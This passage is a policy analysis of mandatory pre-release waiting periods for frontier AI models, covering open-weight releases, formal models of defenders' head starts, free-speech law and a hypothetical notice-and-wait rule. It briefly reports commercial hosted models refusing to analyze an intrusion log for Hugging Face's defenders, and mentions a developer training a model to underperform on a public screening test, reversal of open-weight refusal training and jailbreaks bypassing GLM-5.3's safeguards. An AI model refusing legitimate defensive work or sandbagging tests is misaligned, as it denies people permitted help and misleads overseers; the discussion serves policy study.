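| Reasons | The agency must explain its case to a judge to block a deal | The order does not require any | The letter gave no specifics |
| Appeal | A judge decides before the agency can block a deal | The order creates no enforceable rights | Very limited court review |
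| Statistics | An annual report to Congress | None published | None published |

Some of this secrecy is justified. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and attackers might learn what the agency considers possible. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed benchmarks classified but publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. The other features need even less secrecy. The government could set a final date, explain any objection privately to the developer, and publish how many models it had reviewed and how long it took, without revealing its testing techniques.

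The missing deadline probably matters most to a developer. A company selling shares can withdraw its delaying amendment and start the 20-day waiting period, though it rarely wants to. OpenAI had no equivalent step in June. It could have launched anyway, but no statute set a point at which it had waited long enough, and a competitor had just lost two models.

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, provided it uses a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. OpenAI said it was working with the administration on a "repeatable process". Both companies may have to go through the present arrangement's replacement several times a year, so predictable rules could help them more than the occasional chance of quick informal approval.

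### Developers who cannot withdraw a model

According to Axios, the framework excludes open models and says it should not be read as restricting them after release, so an open-weight developer has no 30-day review to join. It remains unclear what would happen if the Commerce Secretary sent such a developer a letter like the one Anthropic received.

If the letter arrived before publication, its rule against foreign access would in effect prohibit publication, because anyone abroad can download weights posted on the open internet. The developer of a hosted model could try to verify its users and continue serving Americans. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that the Court's rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, so such a letter could face a serious challenge. The open-weight developer would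 still have to decide whether to obey it in the meantime.

If the letter arrived three days after publication, as it did for Fable, it would come too late for the copies already downloaded. Khawam argues that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. The eventual remedy for Fable, a new classifier, would not have worked either, because people running their own copies would not have had to install it.

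This gives an open-weight developer two conflicting incentives. It could ask officials for their views well before publishing, since it cannot correct a mistake afterward. Or it could publish quickly and quietly, since the government can do little once the model is out and the framework reportedly leaves released open models alone. A cautious company with government customers would probably consult officials first, while a company that expects a refusal or operates outside the United States has more reason to publish quickly.

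Excluding open models is defensible as long as they trail the best closed ones, because officials will already have examined similar capabilities in a hosted model. But Anthropic's tests of the Amazon report show that the gap can be small for a particular skill. Kimi K2.7, part of a Moonshot series with downloadable models, reproduced the demonstration that had kept Fable off the market for 19 days.

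## What can a delay achieve when released weights cannot be recalled?

Some protection remains after the waiting period for a merger, a share sale or a drug trial ends. A court can still stop the merger, investors have had time to read about the shares, and the drug at first reaches only a few volunteers. Once a developer publishes an AI model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, so a delay helps only if someone acts before the release. During the delay, someone could find a danger in time to stop the release, the developer could fix the model, or other people could prepare.

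### Z.ai's two-week wait

The Chinese company Z.ai announced its GLM-5.3 model on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the weights went online on August 28.

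Z.ai had therefore found the danger before the wait began but published anyway. A wait can prevent a release only if the developer is willing to cancel it or someone else has the power to block it.

Baptista and Chen report that the company tried to fix the model by adding systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and by training the model to reject malicious tasks. People who download the weights can leave out the screening and monitoring. The training to refuse is part of the weights, but Britain's AI Security Institute warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people with access to the weights can often reverse it easily.

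*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but AISI also met little resistance when it tested two earlier Chinese open-weight models. A more durable fix, such as retraining the model without the dangerous material, would probably take much longer than two weeks.

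Preparation is the most promising of the three benefits. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They had less than five months before the release of GLM-5.3's weights made similar capabilities available to anyone.

Finding a security flaw protects users only once they install the fix, and a published fix can show attackers where the flaw is. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test of this on Firefox. Mozilla had published security fixes that had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 used those fixes to develop attacks on six recent Firefox releases, with $1,000 worth of computing. So if a release delay ends after defenders have written fixes but before users have them, users could be less safe than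 the number of repaired flaws suggests.

### Who is delayed?

Withholding a model delays only the people who cannot get its abilities elsewhere. Commey (2026) models this point formally in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, with three groups besides the developer. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state hackers, can steal weights, copy a hosted model's abilities or use a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are numerous and scattered, and many are short of money and staff.

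The developer can keep access controlled, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publish at once with safeguards, or publish at once with hardly any. Commey compares the benefits of each option with the harm from attacks, and adds a one-time loss for publishing weights that nobody can recall.

Each group finds a substitute at a random time, with a constant average rate. In the baseline, adversaries take 1.05 years on average and defenders take 1.43. Whenever adversaries are faster, keeping the model under control gives them more time with its abilities than defenders get. In the baseline, with later years discounted, this advantage is worth about two months. That alone does not justify publishing the model, because publishing also gives those abilities to the opportunists.

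The head start is the option closest to a waiting period. It succeeds if defenders put their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. The chance of that is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is the rate at which adversaries find substitutes, and τ is the length of the head start in years. Commey's baseline has μ = 2.5, so defenders need almost five months on average, and λ = 0.95. The table applies the formula to the waits in Senator Warner's two bills and to two longer ones.

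| Head start | Baseline | Defenders twice as fast | Adversaries find substitutes in six months on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 13% | 24% | 13% |
| 45 days | 25% | 44% | 24% |
| 90 days | 42% | 65% | 37% |
| One year | 70% | 84% | 55% |

Over a few weeks, the defenders' speed matters far more than the adversaries'. Doubling it nearly doubles the chance of success in 21 days, while faster substitutes barely change that chance. A government that imposes a short wait would therefore get more from it by helping hospitals and software maintainers install fixes. The formula also assumes that defenders have the model from the first day, but Warner's bills would give early access to officials, so defenders would benefit only from what officials passed on.

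In Commey's baseline, the best policy is a head start of 1.72 years, slightly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. He warns against reading that length as a recommendation, since it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed. He also tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted publication in 6.8%. Controlled access was best more often when opportunistic misuse was severe and adversaries were slow to find substitutes. Safeguards can be worth having even though experts can remove them, because they may still deter casual misuse.

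These percentages depend on the range of assumptions and are not probabilities that a policy is right. With a wider range, controlled access won 32.3% of the time. Commey chose the inputs to illustrate the argument, and nobody has measured the most important ones, including how long adversaries need.

A more specific weakness of the formal model is its assumption that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. When a foreign developer publishes weights, both groups can download them on the same day. Adversaries might still use them sooner, but the difference would come much more from skill and computing power than from access. The model therefore fits theft better than it fits the foreign releases that dominate the debate about open weights.

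### How much of a head start do defenders need?

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at what defenders do with their time. In the paper, a developer decides how many weeks defenders can use a new AI model before adversaries get it. The two sides then race over the same software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The adversary only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backward from the patch once it is out.

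A better AI model makes each step more likely to succeed in a given week. A step with a 25% weekly chance takes four weeks on average, so adding up the steps gives a rough timetable. With the estimates for Mythos Preview, a defender ships a patch after about ten weeks, while an adversary using the same model has an exploit after about seven. An adversary limited to the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, needs nearly twelve. The adversary usually finishes first if both sides get Mythos Preview together, but the defender has a roughly even chance of finishing first if the adversary has only the older model.

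Giving everyone better AI does not help defenders much. When Landolt and colleagues gave both sides steadily better models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks became more frequent and defenders' losses hardly changed. A gap between the two sides did reduce the losses.

The developer chooses the window *W* that maximizes

developer's payoff = defenders' welfare − *c* × *W*

where *c* is what each week of delay costs the developer. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws to fix, the best window is 24 weeks, or about 168 days. With one flaw it is 12 weeks. When Landolt and colleagues varied the estimated abilities at random for four successive model upgrades, some head start was best in 80% to 95% of cases. The longest wait in Warner's bills is 45 days, which on this timetable would end before the average defender had shipped a single patch.

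A developer may choose a shorter window than society would want, because it bears the cost of delay while most of the benefit goes to others. The formula counts the defenders' welfare in full. A developer that gave their welfare only half as much weight would act as if each week of delay cost twice as much, and so would choose a shorter window. This is a reasonable argument for a compulsory minimum window.

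The exact figure of 168 days (24 weeks) deserves little confidence. Landolt and colleagues got the weekly success rates by asking GPT-5.1 to play five security experts and judge the evidence from benchmarks. They had no public data on what delay costs a developer, so they tried a range of values and picked one. The finding that a head start helps is more reliable, but it also depends on the assumption that adversaries stay one generation behind until the window closes. If someone else publishes an equally good model in week 10, the remaining 14 weeks delay the developer's customers without holding back the adversary.

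### Could a compulsory wait make models worse?

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a paper marked preliminary and incomplete, argues that a compulsory wait would lower the quality of what developers release. Two firms are each building a model that gets better and safer with time. The first to release wins the larger share *α* of the market. A firm that releases at time *t* earns

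e^(−*rt*) × *v*(*q*(*t*)) × market share

where *q*(*t*) is the model's quality, *v* is what customers will pay for it, and *r* measures how much less a later profit is worth. Because each firm fears that the other will go first, both release too early. In the paper's example they release at time 0.38, when 2.64 would be best for society.

Qi then considers a rule that requires firms to announce that a model is finished and wait for a period *Δ* before releasing it, without improving it in the meantime. The paper concludes that firms would announce exactly *Δ* earlier and release at the same time as before, with a worse model. In the paper's example, a wait of 0.19 would cut quality from about 0.32 to 0.17 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

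That conclusion does not follow from the paper's formula. A compulsory wait multiplies a firm's profit from every possible announcement date by the same factor, e^(−*rΔ*), so the most profitable date stays the same. Both firms would still announce at 0.38 and would release the same model later. In the example, early releases also do more harm than good, so delaying them would, if anything, help slightly.

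A weaker version of the worry is still plausible. If the law froze the model during the wait, a developer with a fixed launch date, such as a big customer's deadline, would have to stop work 30 days sooner and might cut its own safety testing to do so. Qi acknowledges that the problem disappears if developers are allowed to keep improving the model while they wait. But officials would then be testing a different model from the one they had agreed to examine.

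Qi also assumes that a better model does less harm, which is sensible for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. But in deliberate hacking, a more capable model can do more harm because it is more useful to an attacker. Qi prefers a minimum quality standard, which firms cannot satisfy by announcing early. Unlike a waiting period, this would require officials to define the standard first.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

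The time it takes open-weight models to match the best closed ones limits how much a national delay can achieve. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the gap in general ability at about three months. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The overall gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grew because nobody released a better open-weight model in the following month.

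Estimates of the lag are longer for hacking. In July 2026 AISI put open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Later that year, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry of the research group Epoch AI, gave that figure for GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's own estimate for general ability was four months in May, up from an earlier average of three. Whether the gap is shrinking therefore depends on the skill and the test.

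It is also uncertain which skills open models lag in most. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as a closed model from the previous December but matched one from February on hacking. By this measure, it was closer to the frontier on hacking than overall, the reverse of Epoch's result. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) cautions that a single set of tests can mislead when it spans several years, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era.

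Someone who can download a model may still be unable to run it. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized chips for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. A lone criminal is unlikely to own that many but could rent them, and prices can be very low. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with a leading closed model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a less capable Chinese open-weight model.

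When a developer launches a powerful hosted model, the lag is roughly the time defenders have before anyone can download something similar. Delaying the launch could lengthen that period if the developer gave defenders access in the meantime. It might also slow foreign rivals that train their own models on the hosted model's answers. When an American developer wants to publish weights, the value of a delay depends on how the model compares with the best weights already online. When Amazon published Ergo on December 1, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a higher overall score and had been available for almost four weeks. A 30-day wait would have delayed Ergo until the end of the month, but anyone who wanted that level of general ability could have downloaded Kimi.

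### No remedy afterward, or substitutes anyway

The strongest argument for a waiting period is that the developer's means of correcting a mistake are, in AISI's words, "lost permanently" once the weights are out. A mistake is therefore much more serious.

Suppose a model's new hacking skill causes $100 million of damage a month. If the model is hosted and the developer withdraws it after a month, catching the problem before release would have saved $100 million. If the weights are public and the damage continues for four years, until defenders have closed most of the holes, catching it before release would have saved $4.8 billion. So a test could easily be worth its cost for an open model even if it is too expensive to require for a hosted one.

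Substitute models are the strongest objection to delay because they reduce the damage it can prevent. If a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model three months later, stopping the first release saves only $300 million, since the damage after that would have happened anyway. A 30-day delay that ends in publication saves at most about $100 million, plus any later damage avoided because of what defenders fixed during the wait.

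Delaying a model's release also keeps it from defenders. In July 2026 the model-sharing company Hugging Face investigated a break-in by an AI agent. Commercial hosted models refused to analyze the evidence because it contained real attack commands, so the team used its own copy of GLM-5.2 to work through more than 17,000 recorded events. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both may be right, since most hospitals lack the expert engineers that Hugging Face has.

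Congress cannot order Z.ai or Moonshot to delay a release. It might be able to keep their weights off American websites, but people could still download them from sites abroad. Commey points out that US controls on chip exports may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a company from publishing weights it has already trained.

But a substitute undermines a delay only if it is good at the particular task that makes the delayed model dangerous. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, British and American government testers found it well below the newest closed models on hacking, according to Aspen Digital. If an American developer had been about to publish weights as capable as those closed models, stopping or delaying the release would have kept that skill from most attackers for some months, because no foreign model available for download that week could have replaced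 them. Substitutes also arrive sooner if every developer publishes because it expects another to do so soon. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 without an American law requiring it to, which shows that a Chinese developer will sometimes wait, although its two-week delay was much shorter than the 12 or 24 weeks that Landolt and colleagues calculated.

A delay is therefore most useful for an open-weight model that would be clearly better than every downloadable one at something dangerous. Ergo was not ahead on general ability, and a rule covering every American open-weight release would mostly delay models like it. Officials could instead compare a new model with the best weights already online, skill by skill, and end the wait early if the new model added nothing dangerous. They would have to repeat the comparison often, since Moonshot's lead over Amazon on December 3 came from a model that was 29 days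 old.

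## Would a mandatory wait before publishing model weights survive a free-speech challenge?

A short, fixed wait would probably survive a free-speech challenge. If judges decide that weights are speech, they would be more likely to strike down a rule that let officials block publication without going to court. Closing a merger or giving a patient a drug is not speech, so the waiting periods for those activities don't raise this problem. But a developer that publishes weights can argue that the government is stopping it from publishing information.

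The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and US courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means forbidding speech in advance or requiring official permission for it, instead of punishing it afterward. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had not shown that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

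In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. According to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on it. A government trying to hold back model weights could also have to drop its case if a foreign developer published equally capable ones.

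### The film censor's deadline

Licensing schemes for speech can survive if they have the right safeguards. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland conceded the film would have been approved, but convicted him anyway. The law gave the censors no deadline, and a film they rejected stayed off the screen until its exhibitor won in court. In the only reported case that shows how long this took, the first court ruling came after four months and the final one after six.

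Maryland's highest court had overturned the censors in every reported case. But an exhibitor with little money at stake in one film might not sue, so the censors' decision could be final in practice. The Supreme Court reversed Freedman's conviction and set three conditions:

- Any restraint before a court rules must be brief, last for a fixed time and only preserve the existing situation.
- The courts must reach a final decision promptly.
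- The censor must either issue a license or go to court, and must prove there that the film is unprotected.

The Court pointed to a New York law on obscene books as a model. That law required a hearing within a day after both sides had joined the dispute, and a decision within two days after the hearing ended. Justices William Douglas and Hugo Black would have banned film censorship altogether, however quick the review. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland*, Maryland rewrote its law to meet the Court's conditions and kept censoring films until 1981, while every other state that still censored films stopped within two years.

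Merger review nearly meets these conditions, although Congress did not design it for speech. The second request fits them least well because it can extend the wait by months. Open-ended approval fails much more clearly because an agency can prevent publication just by not replying.

### Code that people read

These safeguards matter only if weights count as speech, or if delaying them restricts someone else's speech. The argument that weights are speech starts with encryption software. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, but the State Department treated it as an export and refused him a license. In 1999 a divided Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that his source code was protected because cryptographers use such code to explain ideas to each other. The court then withdrew its opinion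 to rehear the case, which ended without a new ruling.

Programmers write and read source code. A computer usually runs a translated version called object code, which people seldom read. The judges in *Bernstein* expressly left open whether object code is protected, as the Third Circuit pointed out in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). Mark and Scher nevertheless take *Bernstein* to mean that object code is unprotected.

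Two other appeals courts went further than the Ninth Circuit in some respects. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit held that even object code can be speech between programmers. But it upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

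Both courts used intermediate scrutiny, under which the government needs an important reason and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. Strict scrutiny is tougher and requires a compelling reason and a narrowly tailored rule. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on LessWrong, is therefore too confident when it says that courts consistently protect code and that restraints on publishing it face strict scrutiny.

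The Third Circuit's decision of February 12, 2026 makes it harder to assume that the First Amendment protects publishing model weights. Defense Distributed publishes files for 3D-printing guns, and New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to residents without a manufacturer's license. The court held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. Judges have to consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose, and what it communicates. The court added that an act is not speech just because it can teach something, and gave bank robbery as an example.

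Defense Distributed lost because it did not explain enough about its files in its complaint and had turned down a chance to add the details. The court therefore never decided whether files for printing guns are speech or whether New Jersey's law was a prior restraint.

### Numbers that machines run

In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that weights are instructions to a machine. Nobody can read through a model's billions of numbers and say what it will answer, the way an engineer can read a short program and explain it. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also treats releasing weights as conduct, but leaves more room to protect people's access to a model's answers.

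In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) argues that a language model's weights record a collection of human speech that its developer selected. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained on MSNBC. The Supreme Court has protected editorial choices about other people's speech, even when a company makes them with algorithms. Paradis adds that although people cannot read weights directly, they cannot read the marks on a CD either, and the recording is still protected.

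The two sides even disagree about which part of an AI system has the stronger claim to First Amendment protection. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights. Paradis would protect weights more than most algorithms, because most algorithms are instructions for doing something.

Paradis's argument is persuasive against a law aimed at a model's opinions. If the government delayed models that it considered too liberal, it would struggle to argue that it was regulating only a machine. The argument is weaker against a law aimed at hacking, because a working attack breaks into a computer regardless of what its author wanted to say. A model also differs from a CD, which plays back a performance that someone chose to record, because it answers questions its developer never saw.

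The answers to the Third Circuit's questions could vary by release. Most people who download a large open-weight model want to run it, which favors the government. But a university lab might publish a small altered model to show other researchers that a safety method fails, and those researchers might need to examine the weights to check the result. That looks much more like Bernstein's use of code. A rule limited to the most capable models would avoid many of these cases, but it would still cover a researcher's modified copy of a frontier model.

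### Hosted access is a different question

With a hosted model, the dispute is about the model's outputs instead of its weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* distinguishes the theory that treats weights as code from the theory that treats outputs as protected speech. Salib (2024) argues that outputs are not protected speech, while TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that they are.

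One early ruling favored Salib's side. In a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida wrote in May 2025 that the defendants had not shown why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". The judge was deciding only whether the case could go forward. Even if a model has no speech rights, its users may. The Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, and Mark and Scher expect courts to protect people who use a language model to express themselves.

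A short delay to a hosted model would affect those users little, since they could still use every older model. Delaying only the weights while the hosted version stays available would be even easier to defend against a claim based on users' rights. Rozenshtein accepts that a limit on weights might violate those rights if it kept people from using a model, but notes that most people don't need the weights to use one. Researchers who study a model's internal workings do need them.

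### What companies may say while selling shares

Securities law already combines a waiting period with limits on speech. A company can't offer shares before filing, and the SEC can treat publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer. After filing, the company can make oral offers, but most written ones must meet the rules for a prospectus. Lawyers call the time when these limits apply the quiet period. Companies can still publish ordinary factual information about their business during it. When *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's 2004 IPO, Google added the interview to its prospectus.

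The Supreme Court has never directly decided whether these limits are constitutional, but in *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Association* (1978) it gave information about securities as an example of communication the government may regulate. Speech that proposes a sale gets less protection than political or scientific speech, and the Court has suggested that the usual rule against prior restraint may not apply to advertising. The limits are also meant to protect buyers, who know far less than the company selling the shares and could be persuaded by early hype before they have seen the risks.

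This reasoning applies poorly to researchers who give weights away. The Securities Act defines an offer as an attempt to dispose of a security "for value", and a lab that posts a free download is not asking anyone for money. A company that publishes weights to attract paying cloud customers has a commercial motive, but newspapers also publish for profit without losing First Amendment protection. A wait would also hold back the weights themselves, not just advertising for them.

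Courts have also been careful about extending financial regulation to publishers. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the law on registering investment advisers did not cover newsletters offering general advice, so it did not have to decide whether banning them would be constitutional. *Vartuli*, a Second Circuit case from 2000, is more useful to the government. The court held that a program's instructions to buy and sell currency futures were not protected speech because customers were supposed to follow them mechanically. But that argument depends on what the software did, so it would apply to model weights released for free without relying on securities law.

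### Twenty-one days, or a 90-day veto

The table assumes that a court decides weights are speech and applies *Freedman* in full. It compares merger review with Senator Warner's 21-day bill, S. 5061, and a hypothetical law that bars release for 90 days and lets an agency refuse permission without going to court.

| Condition | Merger review | S. 5061 | 90-day agency veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, fixed restraint before a court rules | Mostly, but a second request can take months to answer | Yes, 21 days | No, because a refusal lasts until the developer overturns it |
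| Prompt court decision | A judge is assigned quickly, but a final ruling can take longer | No refusal for a court to review | Not guaranteed |
| Government goes to court and carries the burden | Yes | Only to collect fines, since it cannot refuse a release | No |

S. 5061 does well as long as the wait ends after 21 days. But if a court read its ambiguous penalty clause as requiring developers to wait for the NSA's guidance, the restraint would have no fixed end.

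Another difference from film censorship could hurt the bill. *Freedman* allowed a short pause so that a judge could decide whether a film was protected, but S. 5061 would delay every covered model, including harmless ones, without involving a judge. The government would have to justify the delay by what officials and defenders could do in that time. A fixed limit is not enough by itself, since appeals courts have struck down rules requiring 20 or 30 days' notice for demonstrations. However, demonstrators often need to respond to news within days, while a model is usually still useful three weeks later.

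The veto would probably fail this test. If the developer first had to go through two internal appeals of 90 days each, as in the Romney bill, it could wait 270 days before reaching a judge. By comparison, getting a first court ruling took four months under the Maryland law in Freedman. Congress could fix the veto by requiring the agency to sue before day 90 and setting a short deadline for the court to rule.

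Whether *Freedman* applies in full depends partly on how the law selects models. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court did not require *Freedman*'s procedures for park permits issued without regard to a speaker's message, although officials still needed clear standards. A threshold of 10^26 training operations also ignores content. S. 5061 instead selects models by their dangerous capabilities. Testing whether a model can explain how to make a biological weapon depends on the content of its answers, while testing whether it can break into a computer measures what it does.

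Mark and Scher think that courts might apply strict scrutiny to tests of that second kind, but that the government could still win. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government ban even training terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that an attack was imminent. The government would have a harder time defending a delay for a model no more dangerous than one already online, because the delay would achieve very little.

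### Questions still before the courts

No court has decided whether model weights are speech, or whether a mandatory wait before publishing them is a prior restraint. The Supreme Court also has not ruled on the First Amendment status of software in general or of AI outputs.

In a separate dispute, xAI sued over California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish information about their training data. A federal judge refused to block the law on March 4, 2026, but LawAI reports that he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, and the company has appealed. Although the case concerns forced disclosure rather than delay, it could affect a waiting-period law that required public reports. It would perhaps have less effect on one that used confidential filings.

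The gun-file case could matter more. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code" even without further evidence that the code is expressive. New Jersey at first declined to respond. The Court requested a response on September 24, and the state filed its opposition on November 25, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). As of December 2, the Court had not said whether it would hear the case. Even if Defense Distributed won, an AI developer would still have to show that its weights communicate something to the people who download them.

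## How would a notice-and-wait rule for AI releases work, day by day?

The rule below is a hypothetical example. It borrows mainly from merger review and leaves out the features that let other agencies turn a deadline for objecting into a requirement for their approval.

1. A developer must notify a federal testing agency before it releases a model that used more than a set amount of training computation, or that scores above a set level on a published screening test.
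2. A filing is complete when it contains every item on a list in the statute, including working access to the model.
3. The developer may not release the model for 30 days after a complete filing.
4. The agency may extend the wait once, by giving written reasons and listing what it needs. The wait then ends 30 days after the developer answers.
5. If the agency does nothing, the developer may release the model when the wait ends.
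6. Only a federal judge can block the release for longer.
7. The agency may end the wait early.
8. The agency publishes figures on its reviews every quarter.

The natural choice of agency is CAISI, which already tests models for the Commerce Department.

### Who has to file

A law can identify advanced models by the computation that went into them, their capabilities, risks, novelty or expected use, all options covered in LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. Computation is the easiest to check, but a fixed threshold goes out of date. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second, and officials kept raising the limit as ordinary computers overtook it. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

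Two versions of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, addressed this problem differently. An early draft covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute, which would have included efficient new models. The final version dropped this second test and covered only models above the threshold that also cost more than $100 million to train. The illustrative rule follows the early draft because a model that is cheap to train can be just as dangerous.

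Nobody can measure a model's capabilities until the model exists, which is a serious drawback for a law on training but not for one on releases. The screening test has to be public, unlike the White House's classified test, so that a developer can run it and know the same day whether it must file. A developer could train a model to do badly on a public test, but the computation threshold would still apply to most large models.

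Risk would be the most direct test for who must file, but it is the hardest to measure, so the rule leaves it to the review. Under merger law, the size of a deal similarly determines who files, and officials consider competition afterwards.

Congress should also say expressly that the agency may change both thresholds. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so an implied power to change the thresholds would invite lawsuits. Even with an express power, amending a regulation can take months to years unless Congress shortens the procedure.

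### What makes a filing complete

The statutory list would include the final model, a version without its safeguards, the developer's test results, and a plan for the release. Outside testers already receive some of this. For its review of GPT-5.6 Sol, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) had the final model, a version without safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning. If the developer plans to publish the weights, testers should also be able to fine-tune the model (train it further), because anyone who downloads it can.

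The illustrative rule lets neither the agency nor the developer decide alone when a filing is complete, because the agency could restart the wait, as the FDA did with thalidomide, and the developer could leave out whatever looked bad. The developer certifies that the filing is complete, and the 30-day wait starts at once. The agency then has five working days to list everything that is missing in a single letter, and a judge settles any disagreement within a week. A developer that certified falsely would pay a daily fine, and its 30 days would run from the day it supplied the missing item.

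During the wait, the developer could share the model with testers and partners it chose. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, also proposes this. When officials limited GPT-5.6's first customers, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to the security news site teiss.

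### Why 30 days

Evaluators have usually had much less than 30 days. Most of the table comes from a list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled with an AI model and spot-checked. It covers only models with published testing times, so it may not be typical.

| Model | Released | Evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
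| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Access four weeks ahead, three weeks of work |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Britain's AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Britain's AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Another evaluator, Apollo Research, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that independent organizations have rarely had access more than a few weeks before a launch.

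Evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). They can run existing tests and try basic attacks, but usually lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. That is four weeks, so a 30-day wait just covers it, or falls slightly short around public holidays.

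*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) makes a respectable case for a shorter period, suggesting that developers voluntarily give CAISI a model two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found a serious cyber threat, it would alert CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which could use an existing response fund to help local governments, businesses and others protect themselves. Ball and Frazier argue that developers would agree in order to avoid blame for an attack and to head off compulsory rules.

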